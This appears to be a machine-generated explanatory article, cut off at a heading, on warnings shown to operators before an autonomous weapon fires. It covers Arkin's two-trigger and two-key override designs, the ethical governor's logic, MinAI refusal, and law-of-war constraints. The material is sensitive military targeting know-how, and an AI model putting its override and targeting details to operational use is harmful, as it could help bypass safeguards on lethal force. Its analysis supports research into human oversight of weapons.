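# Runtime warnings to human operators before an autonomous weapon fires

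## Autonomous weapons, their operators and the place of a warning

A runtime warning is a message shown to a weapon's operator during a mission, before the weapon fires, when the intended shot would break the laws of war or the military's own orders. Suppose a drone operator has found a group of enemy fighters on the video feed and is about to fire. The operator then sees a warning that the group is standing in a cemetery and that the rules for this mission forbid firing into cemeteries. The operator can let the fighters go or fire anyway.

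In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed showing operators of armed robots a runtime warning and making them act a second time before the weapon fires. They did not test the warning.

Such a message gives the operator more information before a lethal decision, but it may not improve the decision. The operator may already have seen the headstones, or the map may be out of date. The message may be the fortieth that day, and the fighters may walk off while the operator reads it. Most of the evidence on these points comes from people responding to machine alerts in other kinds of work, and how far it applies to shooting has to be judged case by case.

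### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs autonomous weapons in the American military. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if it, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the word "human" had been removed. The change makes little difference, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person. For a runtime warning, the relevant operator is the person who can fire the weapon, stop it, or override its refusal to fire.

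The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets and time the shot, but it attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is specific enough, but "any tank of a given model" is too broad.

Autonomous weapons are old by this definition. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives an arguable case from the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find an enemy radar by its emissions and destroy it. A newer case is the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that stays in the air looking for a target and then flies into it.

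Putting a warning on an autonomous weapon is awkward, because the weapon does not seem to be acting autonomously if an operator has to pull the trigger, let alone pull it twice. In a later paper for the UN's disarmament office, Arkin uses a definition of lethal autonomy that requires an attack with neither human initiation nor human confirmation. A weapon that waits for a second trigger pull does not meet that definition for that shot.

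The solution is to distinguish what a weapon can do from how a military operates it. The directive allows for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the defence company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission cycle alone. An operator must still make the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. A runtime warning suits this arrangement, in which the machine could act alone but a person still decides.

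It can be very hard for outsiders to tell which arrangement was in force. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described possible autonomous attacks in Libya by the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. Its manufacturer disputes that the weapon acted autonomously and maintains that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Outsiders could not establish whether anybody was in a position to receive a warning.

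The official wording is also due for revision. According to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS wants the definition to cover the targeting software as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. Under that definition, a legal check could come well before the weapon fires, when software first adds someone or something to a target list.

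### Where a warning can reach a person

People can control an autonomous weapon by approving each shot, by supervising it with the power to stop it, or by setting its mission beforehand and then leaving it alone. These roles are often called "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

A warning fits most easily where the operator approves each shot, because there is already a pause between choosing the target and releasing the weapon. The warning only has to arrive before that pause ends. On earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, another loitering munition, operators did most of the flying themselves and gave up control only for the final dive, so a warning about a cemetery would have to come before the dive to be useful.

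Supervision is harder because the weapon will attack unless the supervisor stops it, so the supervisor has to notice the message, understand it and intervene before the weapon fires. If the software has already found that a shot would break a rule, it makes more sense for the weapon to hold fire and request a decision than to continue the attack and rely on a person to stop it. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a component along these lines. The ethical governor checks each proposed attack against a set of rules and blocks the ones that fail, and the operator is notified of the possible violation. The supervisor can then release a blocked shot instead of having to stop one in time.

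A runtime warning would fit within existing American policy. A Department of Defense directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time, an area and other operational limits that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a runtime warning, but the resemblance is limited because the rule concerns intentions, and an operator may fully intend a shot that the law forbids. The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can understand and use to see the system's status and switch functions on and off, but a weapon could meet these requirements without ever showing anyone a legal rule.

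The US advocacy group ARI argued in April 2026 that automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine too much) and short decision windows turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It asked Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. Five seconds is enough time to read a warning such as "target in cemetery", but probably not enough to check whether it is true.

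Long experience with supervised weapons is of limited help here. ARI's examples of established systems include Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx, which defend ships and ground forces against aircraft and missiles. Their operators' main problem is usually identifying the object on the radar. In the cemetery, the operator may have identified the fighters correctly and still be about to break a rule.

When people only set the mission beforehand, nobody is there to receive a runtime warning. Some weapons are meant to work this way, and some military writers defend the arrangement as real human control. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them their missions and choose when and where to use them. He wants policy to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation.

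The argument is right that a great deal of judgement comes early. But as Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the person who activates the weapon does not know the specific target, or when and where the force will land. A planner with a good map can draw a boundary around the cemetery before launch, but cannot be warned then about a funeral that begins an hour later, outside the boundary, on the road to the graves. Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining limits on the weapon's targets, area and running time with measures to keep civilians out of its surroundings and a human able to supervise and step in. A runtime warning can strengthen only the last of these.

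### The law and the orders behind the message

Before software can raise a warning, someone has to turn legal duties and military orders into constraints, which are machine-readable rules that forbid or require an attack. The most important legal duties are distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, which the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out in detail.

Distinction means telling fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and aiming only at the former. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A cemetery is normally a civilian object, so attacking the cemetery itself would be unlawful. But the fighters do not become civilians by being in a cemetery, so distinction alone does not settle the operator's case.

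Proportionality limits attacks on lawful targets. It forbids an attack if the attacker should expect harm to civilians and civilian property that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no agreed way to measure one against the other, and the test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not on what then happens. An attack on ten fighters that would also damage some old headstones would probably be proportionate. An attack on ten fighters at the edge of a funeral with sixty mourners might very well not be, and even if software counted all seventy people perfectly, somebody would still have to judge whether the expected harm was excessive.

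The duty of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This last obligation is the strongest legal basis for a runtime warning, because a warning is one way either problem can become apparent. The obligation does not require the operator to obey every warning, since one that is usually wrong does not make either problem apparent.

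Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given mission. They are often stricter than the law, but they cannot permit what the law forbids. A commander might ban all fire into cemeteries to avoid angering the local population, even where the law would allow it. The warning in the opening example would then be correct, but an operator who fired would be disobeying an order without necessarily committing a war crime.

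A message that a shot is "forbidden" doesn't tell the operator whether the law forbids it or only the orders do. The operator badly needs to know this, because a superior may be able to lift an order but nobody can lift the law. The directive lists the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement together as things that operators must follow, which is fine as policy but gives little help to somebody designing a screen. The software by Arkin and colleagues allows for the distinction. Each constraint has a short and a detailed description in words, along with a flag that marks it as active, which lets a military define the rules for one mission within a larger set.

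### How people misuse machine advice

A correct warning can still fail if the operator responds badly, and researchers have named the main ways this happens.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces omission errors, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the machine gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. If the cemetery is missing from the map, no warning appears, and an operator who takes this as clearance and fires makes an omission error. If the map wrongly marks a vehicle park as a cemetery, an operator who heeds the warning and lets the fighters go makes a commission error.

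Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects a machine's advice when following it would have been better. An operator who has seen the system make a mistake once might dismiss a correct warning later.

Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to alarms after many false or unimportant ones. Enough repetition makes dismissing the message a habit, whatever the operator thinks of the machine.

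These failings make the design hard to tune. Adding constraints to the software should leave fewer cases in which the operator could misread the lack of a warning, but it will also put more messages on the screen, many of them trivial.

### What "better" would mean

A warning might reduce unlawful shots, reduce the number of lawful shots lost, or make responsibility clearer. A design can do well on one of these and badly on another, so the two-trigger design has to be assessed on each separately.

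The obvious aim of a warning is to reduce unlawful shots. It prevents one only if the shot would have been unlawful, the operator would otherwise have fired, and the message led the operator to hold back. A warning to an operator who had already noticed the headstones and was taking their finger off the trigger prevents nothing, although it would look like a success in the log.

A warning may cause an operator to give up a lawful shot because it is false, or to lose one while reading it, even if it is true but irrelevant. Losing a lawful shot can do harm, because the fighters who get away may go on to kill people, including civilians. The Department of Defense says that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." If a system warned before every shot and its operator always obeyed, it would fire no unlawful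 shots but would be useless as a weapon. Warnings could in principle also save lawful shots, if operators came to trust that no message meant no problem and stopped hesitating over good targets. But that same trust produces omission errors when the map is wrong.

Clearer responsibility means being able to establish afterwards who fired, what they knew at the time and which rule they set aside. In an article by the technology writer Paul Hyman, Arkin describes a message sent to military lawyers for review after the action, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal engagements. Such a record could be useful even if warnings never changed an operator's decision. It could also do harm, because operators who expect a lawyer to read every override may hold fire on lawful targets to protect themselves, and an operator who fired unlawfully when no warning appeared can use its absence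 as a defence.

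## The two-trigger design and its alternatives

The runtime warning is part of an interface that Arkin and colleagues call the responsibility advisor. The advisor tells people what they are authorising when they deploy an armed robot or take control of it, and records their acceptance. Most of it concerns the planning stage. Arkin and colleagues describe the warning before a shot in only a few sentences, which leave some important details open.

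### The warning and the second pull

In Arkin's system, a weapon can fire only while a variable called permission-to-fire is true. The ethical governor normally sets this variable, and it gives permission only if no constraint forbids the shot and at least one requires it. Arkin and colleagues want the mission's rules of engagement to require a robot's use of lethal force, not just permit it, partly because this makes it easier to trace the shot to a person.

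An operator can also set the variable to true by hand. The robot then stops being autonomous and becomes an extension of the soldier, who takes on full responsibility for what it does. The two-trigger design is for this situation:

1. The operator takes direct control, which enables the weapons.
2. The software goes on checking the constraints, although it no longer decides whether the weapon may fire.
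3. The operator tries to fire. If the shot would violate any constraints, a short warning appears that lists them.
4. Only now can the operator fire, by pulling the trigger again. The second pull counts as a fresh acceptance of responsibility.

The warning's wording comes from the constraints. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) gives the constraint that would apply to the cemetery the short description "Cultural Proximity Prohibition". "Target in cemetery" would probably be more useful to an operator with only a few seconds.

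The 2009 design also warns the operator when nothing in the mission orders requires the shot. Suppose enemy fighters are in open country with no civilians nearby, but outside the area where the orders call for attacks. No constraint forbids or requires the shot. Firing may well be lawful, because the laws of war do not require a specific order for every shot at an enemy fighter. The warning is still useful to an operator who has lost track of the mission's boundaries. It could also become a nuisance, since operators are most likely to take manual control when something happens that the orders did not cover. If it looked the same as a warning about a prohibited shot, operators might learn to dismiss both.

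Arkin and colleagues do not specify a minimum delay between the pulls, or whether the second pull should use a different control. They also do not say what should happen if the scene changes between pulls. If sixty mourners arrive after the warning about the cemetery, a simple version of the software would let the second pull go through, and the operator would never see a warning about the mourners. A more careful version would cancel the first pull whenever a new violation appeared, but in a crowded street the operator might then pull the trigger repeatedly without ever firing.

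It is also unclear how the operator gets direct control. Elsewhere, the same report calls it an override when someone sets permission-to-fire to true against the governor's judgement, and an override needs two people. A two-trigger warning after such an override would only remind the operator of violations that two people have already read about. But the warning may be the only safeguard if it applies to a remotely piloted weapon that one person controls from the start.

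### The two-key override

The two-key override releases a shot that the governor has blocked. It requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The screen shows each violated constraint, an explanation of why the software flagged it, and any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator can ask for more detail, down to the text of the relevant law. The operator must then confirm that they understand each violation and check it off separately. Once the override goes through, the system automatically notifies higher authorities, who review whether it was appropriate. The message to military lawyers would also go to international authorities.

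A lone operator can get past a two-trigger warning in the time it takes to pull a trigger twice, while a two-key override takes at least as long as reaching a superior, explaining the situation and working through the list.

Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using the override, and write that "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design". They argue that operators would then have no opportunity to break the laws of war, and that the system could err only by not firing. The second claim is too strong, because a weapon without an override can still fire on a funeral that its sensors failed to detect.

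Arkin and colleagues include the override because of an argument by the political philosopher Michael Walzer. He allows that a statesman or soldier facing an "imminent catastrophe" may have to break the laws of war, and must then bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues want robots to obey the law whatever the consequences, and leave any such exception to humans.

But operators will more commonly want an override because the software is wrong. If the map wrongly marks a vehicle park as a cemetery, an operator who fires on fighters there is not setting any law aside. The check-off procedure suits the catastrophe, where the operator accepts that the rule applies and breaks it anyway, but it works poorly when the map is wrong, because the operator has to acknowledge a violation they don't believe is happening. An extra option such as "this is not a cemetery" would record the disagreement and give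 the superior a factual claim to check. Arkin and colleagues write of "perceived" violations, which allows for software errors, but they don't propose such an option.

#### Where the rule comes from

Arkin and colleagues adapted the two-key rule from the US Department of Defense's 2007 *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*. Its design safety precept 15 requires at least two independent messages, in the proper sequence, before a weapon fires. Each message must result from a separate action by the "authorized entity(ies)", and the messages must not both originate on the vehicle that launches the weapon.

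The original rule does not require two people. The guide defines an authorised entity as an operator or a control element, which can be a machine, so one operator who arms a weapon and then fires it would comply. Arkin and colleagues added the second person and tightened the rule so that neither message may come from the launching vehicle.

In its original form, the safety rule resembles the two-trigger design in requiring two actions and letting one person perform both, but its purpose is to prevent accidents. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives the example of smoke grenades on a ground robot, which should take several actions to launch so that nobody launches one by brushing against the fire control. An operator who has decided to fire into a cemetery will have no difficulty arming and firing in the right order.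 The long-standing use of two actions in weapon safety is therefore not evidence that a second pull improves the operator's judgement.

The two-message rule never had very firm official standing. A study for the 2007 guide compared its precepts with more than 115 documents on policy and practice, and found that neither the US Department of Defense nor the individual services had a policy covering the rule, which was then precept 15. In the Department's updated guide, precept 15 is about standardising controls. The two-message rule is now a detailed consideration under a precept against unintended firing, and its wording has changed from "shall" to "should".

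An example in the newer guide comes closer to what Arkin and colleagues wanted from a second person. An operator mistakenly asks for permission to fire on friendly forces, and a commander who has correctly identified them refuses. The commander catches the mistake because he or she knows something the operator does not. An immediate superior who sees the same video and warning as the operator may make the same mistake.

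### The permission table and its flaw

Arkin and colleagues summarise both kinds of override, forcing a shot and stopping one, in a four-row table. The final permission is the exclusive OR of the governor's setting and the operator's override, so it is true when exactly one of those two is true.

| Governor's permission | Operator's override | Final permission | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | The weapon does not fire |
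| False | True | True | The operator commands the weapon to fire against the governor's recommendation |
| True | False | True | The system is obliged to fire |
| True | True | False | The operator cancels the permission to fire |

The bottom row is an emergency stop. Arkin and colleagues let a single operator use it immediately, with no explanation beforehand, because it only prevents a shot. In Paul Hyman's *Communications of the ACM* article "Ethical Robots", Arkin compares it to "a big red button" that says "don't shoot".

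Each row makes sense on its own, but a problem arises if the governor changes its setting while the operator's override stays on. Arkin and colleagues do not discuss this case, so the analysis that follows is an inference from their table.

Suppose the fighters are crossing an open field and the governor permits an attack. The operator thinks one of them may be a child and presses the emergency stop. The fighters then walk into the cemetery, and the governor withdraws its permission. The operator has not touched the stop again, so the override is still true.

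| Moment | Governor | Operator's stop | Result with exclusive OR | Result with the repair below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters in the field | True | False | True | True |
| Operator presses stop | True | True | False | False |
| Fighters enter the cemetery | False | True | **True** | False |

The weapon now has permission to fire into the cemetery, although both the governor and the operator acted to prevent this. Permission would routinely change in this way because the governor rechecks its constraints each time the robot proposes an action. Permission only allows the robot to fire, but in the simulations that Arkin and colleagues describe in 2012, the robot's default was to attack any enemy it had identified, so the need for permission may be the last barrier to firing.

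The same flaw can block a lawful shot. Suppose two people approve an override against fighters in the cemetery, and the fighters then come out into the field. The governor now permits the attack, so both inputs are true and the weapon locks. This is much less dangerous, but it would baffle the operator.

A programmer might try to avoid the problem by making the override a momentary command that flips the variable once. The governor's next check would then overwrite the result, so an emergency stop could lapse without anybody releasing it. The underlying mistake is to use one input for two opposite requests. A better rule keeps them apart:

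**permission = (governor OR approved override) AND NOT stop**

While the stop is on, permission is false no matter what the governor or anyone else does. This also fits the American safety guides, which call for an abort function that puts the system into a safe state.

The approved override needs limits, because if it stayed on after the first shot, it would also cover the next target. The US Department of Defense recommends considering a period of validity for safety-significant commands, and an override could likewise expire after a set time. Designers could also tie it to one target and to the constraints that the two people checked off. If a funeral then arrived at the cemetery and firing would violate another constraint, the approval would no longer apply.

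### What the researchers built and tested

Arkin and colleagues built part of the responsibility advisor in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. The prototype covers the pre-mission screens. Users enter their name, military ID and the date of their last training, and the software checks these against a stand-in for the military's information network. They pick a mission from a list that commanders have approved. They then go through the mission's obligations one at a time, with related news cases and the applicable law, and click to confirm that they are familiar with each. Next, they see any prohibitions that have changed since their training. Finally, they type their name to accept responsibility.

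To test the advisor, an experimenter played a naive user logging in to run a mission. One of the two scenarios, "Taliban Muster in Cemetery", re-enacted an incident that the Associated Press reported in September 2006. The advisor correctly told the user that the mission obliged them to fire on targets, but prohibited firing on targets near cultural property.

The other scenario came from video footage of an Apache helicopter crew attacking three men planting a roadside bomb. The crew killed two and wounded the third, and the pilot received an instruction to kill the wounded man. The advisor displayed the user's obligations towards prisoners and under the laws of war. Arkin and colleagues count this as a success, but the scenario also shows why advice given before a mission might not be enough. The legal situation changed during the attack, when the man was wounded. By then the crew might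 not have had in mind what they read at base, whereas a runtime warning could appear when the instruction came.

The trial showed that the right text appeared on the screen, but it could not show whether the text would change a decision, since the only user was an experimenter playing a part. Arkin and colleagues wrote that continuing experiments would compare how well users with and without the advice followed the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

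None of the sources checked reports a result from that comparison. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the final report to the Army Research Office, lists warnings to decision-makers in the field among the project's aims. It describes the advisor as "prototyped and demonstrated" and lists a video of an operator interface for the governor, but gives no data on users' decisions. About a year later, Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* still included clear assignment of responsibility among the remaining "daunting problems." The 2012 paper refers readers to the 2009 publications for details of the advisor.

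By his 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Arkin was describing other uses of the governor, such as a small robot that steps in when the relationship between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver deteriorates. He also describes software from the US Naval Postgraduate School that checks an undersea vehicle's mission for ethical violations before they occur. Tests of that software examined whether the vehicle stayed out of forbidden areas and still completed its search. They did not test a human reading a warning. Arkin judged the whole field to be in the early stages of basic research and a decade or two away from the battlefield.

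Even the planned comparison would not have shown what the two-trigger design contributes. It covered the responsibility advisor's advice in general, so a good result might have come entirely from the pre-mission screens. Isolating the design's effect would require comparing three groups of operators: those who see a warning and must pull the trigger again, those who see the same warning and can fire at once, and those who see no warning.

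### From advice to outright refusal

The alternatives differ mainly in how hard they make it to fire after the software has flagged a shot.

| Design | When the software flags a shot | What it takes to fire anyway | Cost if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mission advice | Nothing happens | Nothing | None |
| Two-trigger warning | The operator sees the violations | The same operator pulls again | A short delay |
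| Two-key override | The weapon stays blocked | Two people approve | A longer delay, perhaps the shot |
| Outright refusal | The weapon aborts | No release is available | The shot |

Advice before the mission leaves the operator free at the moment of firing, but it can be detailed. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", a document that sets out the missions a commander authorises, the legal obligations that apply, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which of the system's functions. It can also provide for subordinates near the weapon to monitor it and intervene. People can read the directive when they are not under fire. It could complement a runtime warning by specifying which warnings an operator may dismiss alone and which require a superior.

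A two-trigger warning would fit into what the US Department of Defense calls a deterministic checkpoint, a fixed point where an operator or a piece of software reviews what the system plans to do. The Department recommends simple, predictable software for these checkpoints, so that engineers can verify it even when they cannot verify the AI that made the plan. Such software is easier to build for a rule such as "no fire within this boundary" than for a judgement about excessive civilian harm.

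American guidance already accepts absolute blocks for some shots. It calls for designs that use defined no-fire zones to prevent a robot from firing into its own structure. Few people would want a button to override that block. The designers know where the robot's own parts are, so the block will seldom be wrong, and there is almost never a good reason to fire at them. Legal constraints are harder to enforce with an absolute block because the software has to interpret the scene.

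#### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, try to find legal constraints clear enough for a weapon to refuse an order outright. In their proposal, minimally-just AI (MinAI), people choose the target in the usual way. The weapon then checks the target area for a short list of protected things, such as a Red Cross emblem, a protected site or a sign of surrender. If it detects one that the people who chose the target did not expect, it disobeys the order and switches to a failsafe.

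Galliott and Scholz contrast their design with Arkin's governor, which they regard as the most advanced attempt at "maximally-just" AI. The governor has to reason about everything that is permissible, including proportionality, and about what the mission requires. They argue that so much interpretation creates more opportunities for fatal errors. Their design is much simpler and can only prevent shots. An earlier version, in *AI in Weapons*, describes it as an "elementary suppressor of human-generated lethal action". They consider such a suppressor a moral duty, and the fuller kind of machine ethics optional and possibly unethical.

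When MinAI detects something unexpected, it gives the operator no second trigger, so an operator who thinks the weapon has mistaken a red sign for an emblem still cannot fire. But it responds only to the unexpected. If the operator knows about the cemetery and has selected the fighters in it regardless, the weapon has nothing new to detect and carries out the attack, whereas the two-trigger warning would still appear. MinAI therefore protects against attacks made in ignorance but would do little to prevent a deliberate violation.

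The short list also leaves out many civilian objects. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge just as a passenger train was crossing it, and suggest that AI in weapons might prevent such incidents. But the list would not cover the train, which had no protective emblem and was not signalling surrender. To prevent the strike, the weapon would have to recognise civilian objects in general and judge whether the harm to them was excessive, which is the kind of interpretation MinAI was supposed to avoid.

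The most obvious objection is that enemies could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is illegal, that militaries can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that surveillance might reveal a new emblem. Planners who have uncovered the trick can treat the emblem as expected, so the weapon will no longer abort. This answer is fairly good for a building but weaker for a truck painted an hour ago.

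An enemy might also fool the image recognition. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that software read them as speed limit signs. Another team found no errors on the same signs when it used systems that first locate a sign in the picture and then classify it. Galliott and Scholz find this somewhat reassuring but ask for more research. A person might notice this sort of mistake if the system issues a warning, but has no chance to if it refuses outright.

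In the survey that Arkin reported to the Army, 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man with a positive attitude to robots, so the figure may be weak evidence of what soldiers or people who live in war zones think.

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than humans do. If this argument is right, a perfect legal filter would not make it acceptable for a machine to choose whom to kill. The argument applies less to MinAI and the two-trigger design than to a fully autonomous robot with a governor, because a person has already chosen the target in the first two.

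#### Switching rules and lockouts

In *Humanitarian Algorithms*, Musandu (2014) proposes a different division of labour. The weapon's sensors produce a coded "key" for each target, which records details such as its location and behaviour, the time, and whether it appears hostile, friendly or neutral. The key triggers one of fourteen switching rules. One rule starts an attack that people have approved in advance. Another, for targets that are "not-forbidden", invites a human operator to carry out the attack. A third blocks any attack that the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid.

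Musandu's design nearly reverses the two-trigger design. Arkin and colleagues bring in the operator's judgement when the software has found a violation, whereas Musandu brings it in when the software has found neither a prohibition nor an advance approval. His operator has no way to release a forbidden shot, because the "override" rule can only stop an attack. There is a good case for this, since a person's judgement is most useful where the rules give no answer, and an operator who is never invited to break a rule can't get used to accepting. But the design assumes the software is right about what is forbidden.

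To handle contradictions between rules, Musandu's command module declares a "key clash" whenever a key triggers more than one rule. It then cancels any action that has not yet started and waits for a new key. This is safe in principle, but clashes might be common. One of his rules lets the weapon attack anybody who fires on it, so shots from inside the cemetery would trigger both that rule and the prohibition, and the weapon would wait while under fire. Musandu offers only a concept, with no code, so his paper can't show how often clashes would happen.

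Another kind of block depends on what the weapon has already done. In Arkin and colleagues' 2012 paper, a component called the ethical adaptor keeps a running score called guilt. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with its forecast. In one simulated mission, it forecast no civilian harm from a guided bomb, but the bomb killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building, which raised the score. As the score passes successive thresholds, the robot loses its weapons, starting with the most destructive, until it can only do work such as reconnaissance. The lock is meant to last until people have reviewed the mission, although the researchers say operators might be able to override it if they explicitly accept responsibility and an outside review.

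The two-trigger design treats every shot separately, so an operator might dismiss forty warnings in a day, each with a plausible excuse, without the design registering the pattern. A running score could fill this gap. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) develops the idea for AI systems in general, with a measure that accumulates deviations over a whole course of behaviour and that people can audit in real time. With a similar score for operators, the system could require a superior's approval after a certain number of dismissed warnings. The score would need to allow for false warnings, or it would penalise operators whose inaccurate maps produced more of them.

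*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes software that combines a neural network that predicts ethical risk with explicit rules about obligations, and overrides a robot arm's decisions when the risk is too high. This is closer to MinAI than to the two-trigger design. Stopping is usually safe for the robots it concerns, which handle objects near people, but a weapon that stops may leave soldiers without protection.

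#### When dismissal is worth allowing

Whether operators should be able to override a flag depends on how often the flag is right and whether they can tell when it is. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 flagged shots would be unlawful. Outright refusal would prevent all 20 but also block the 80 lawful shots. With a two-trigger warning, operators might hold fire on 15 of the unlawful shots and 20 of the lawful ones, and so fire five unlawful shots and 60 lawful ones. Many commanders would prefer the warning, but people in the path of the five unlawful shots would be safer with outright refusal.

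The advantage disappears if operators can't distinguish correct warnings from false ones. If they hold fire half the time regardless, they prevent ten unlawful shots and lose 40 lawful ones, the same result as a weapon that refuses half the flagged shots at random. And if 95 of the 100 flagged shots were unlawful, a weapon that refused them all would block only five lawful shots, so there would be little reason to offer a second trigger.

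This suggests using different designs for different constraints. Outright refusal makes sense for a few clear prohibitions that the software can reliably recognise. Involving a superior is more useful where a delay is tolerable and the superior has information that the operator lacks. The two-trigger warning fits the remaining cases, in which the software is often wrong and the operator is well placed to notice the error. None of these designs helps with a violation that the software fails to flag, because the first pull then fires the weapon.

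## How the system decides that a constraint is violated

In Arkin's system, the ethical governor is the component that flags a shot. Its designers tested a prototype in simulation, on an unmanned aircraft hunting enemy units along a set flight path. The logic is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so makes some of its gaps easier to see.

### Four tests before a shot

The governor stores each constraint as a record. This is the one that protects the cemetery, in slightly simpler wording:

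| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Nobody may attack cultural property, including religious buildings |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" means that the software has identified the target with enough certainty. Another field assigns each constraint to a class, such as proportionality. The class affects only the order in which the software applies the constraints. The software keeps prohibitions from the laws of war in long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the rules of engagement for the current mission in short-term memory.

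The governor applies these rules using evidence from the aircraft's perception software, which gives each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty. Before the mission, people set a minimum certainty for each class. If the minimum for combatants were 0.9 and the software classed a group as combatants with a certainty of 0.85, the aircraft could not attack the group, though it might manoeuvre for a better look. The governor then turns the sensor readings, map data and proposed attack into statements such as "target is within kill zone".

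Four tests follow:

1. The software must have identified the target with enough certainty (D).
2. Every active prohibition (F₁, F₂ and so on) must be false.
3. At least one obligation (O₁, O₂ and so on) must be true.
4. There must be a weapon and a release position that keep the expected collateral damage within a limit (P).

**permission = D AND NOT (F₁ OR F₂ OR …) AND (O₁ OR O₂ OR …) AND P**

The fourth test searches for an acceptable weapon and release position. The software starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that violate a prohibition and picks the remaining one with the least estimated carnage. If the estimated carnage is still too high for a target of this importance, or if no position remains, the software tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it holds fire.

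Only the second and third tests have a warning. Arkin and colleagues describe no message for a target that the software couldn't identify, or for collateral damage above the limit. This hardly matters while the weapon is autonomous, because it holds fire if any test fails. But an operator who has taken control could fire a shot without learning that it failed the first or fourth test.

### The fighters in the cemetery

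In the first scenario, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it may attack. It proposes an attack, and the governor produces four relevant statements:

- The target is within the kill zone.
- The target is discriminated.
- The target is near a cultural landmark.
- The target is a muster, meaning an assembled group of soldiers.

The first test succeeds. In the second, both conditions of the Cultural Proximity Prohibition are true, so the governor blocks the attack without checking the obligations.

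Now suppose that an operator has taken control and pulls the trigger. Arkin and colleagues give no sample message, but one built from the record might look like this:

> **WARNING: Cultural Proximity Prohibition**
> Origin: laws of war
> Target is near a cultural landmark.
> Pull trigger again to fire.

The second line is doubtful. The full description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the logical form forbids attacks on any identified target near such property. Fighters don't gain legal protection by standing among graves, so this looks more like a mislabeled rule of engagement. An operator who knows the law might dismiss the warning as a mistake even if the mission's orders did forbid the shot.

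The rule also takes no account of whether mourners are present. It would apply to ten fighters alone in the cemetery but not to ten fighters in a funeral procession on the road outside, if the road was far enough away. Somebody has to set that distance. If it is too short, the software will miss damage to the cemetery, and if it is too long, the software will issue warnings throughout a town with a mosque on every other street.

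The other half of the rule, "TargetDiscriminated", is false if the software can't identify the people in the cemetery, and that makes the whole prohibition false. An autonomous weapon would still hold fire because of the first test, but an operator in control could fire at unidentified people among the graves and get no warning about the cemetery. Raising the minimum certainty would make these missing warnings more common, even though it sounds like a safety measure. This is an inference from the rule's logical form. An easy fix would be to apply the prohibition to any shot near a landmark when a person is firing, whether or not the software has recognised the target.

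### The convoy near the hospital

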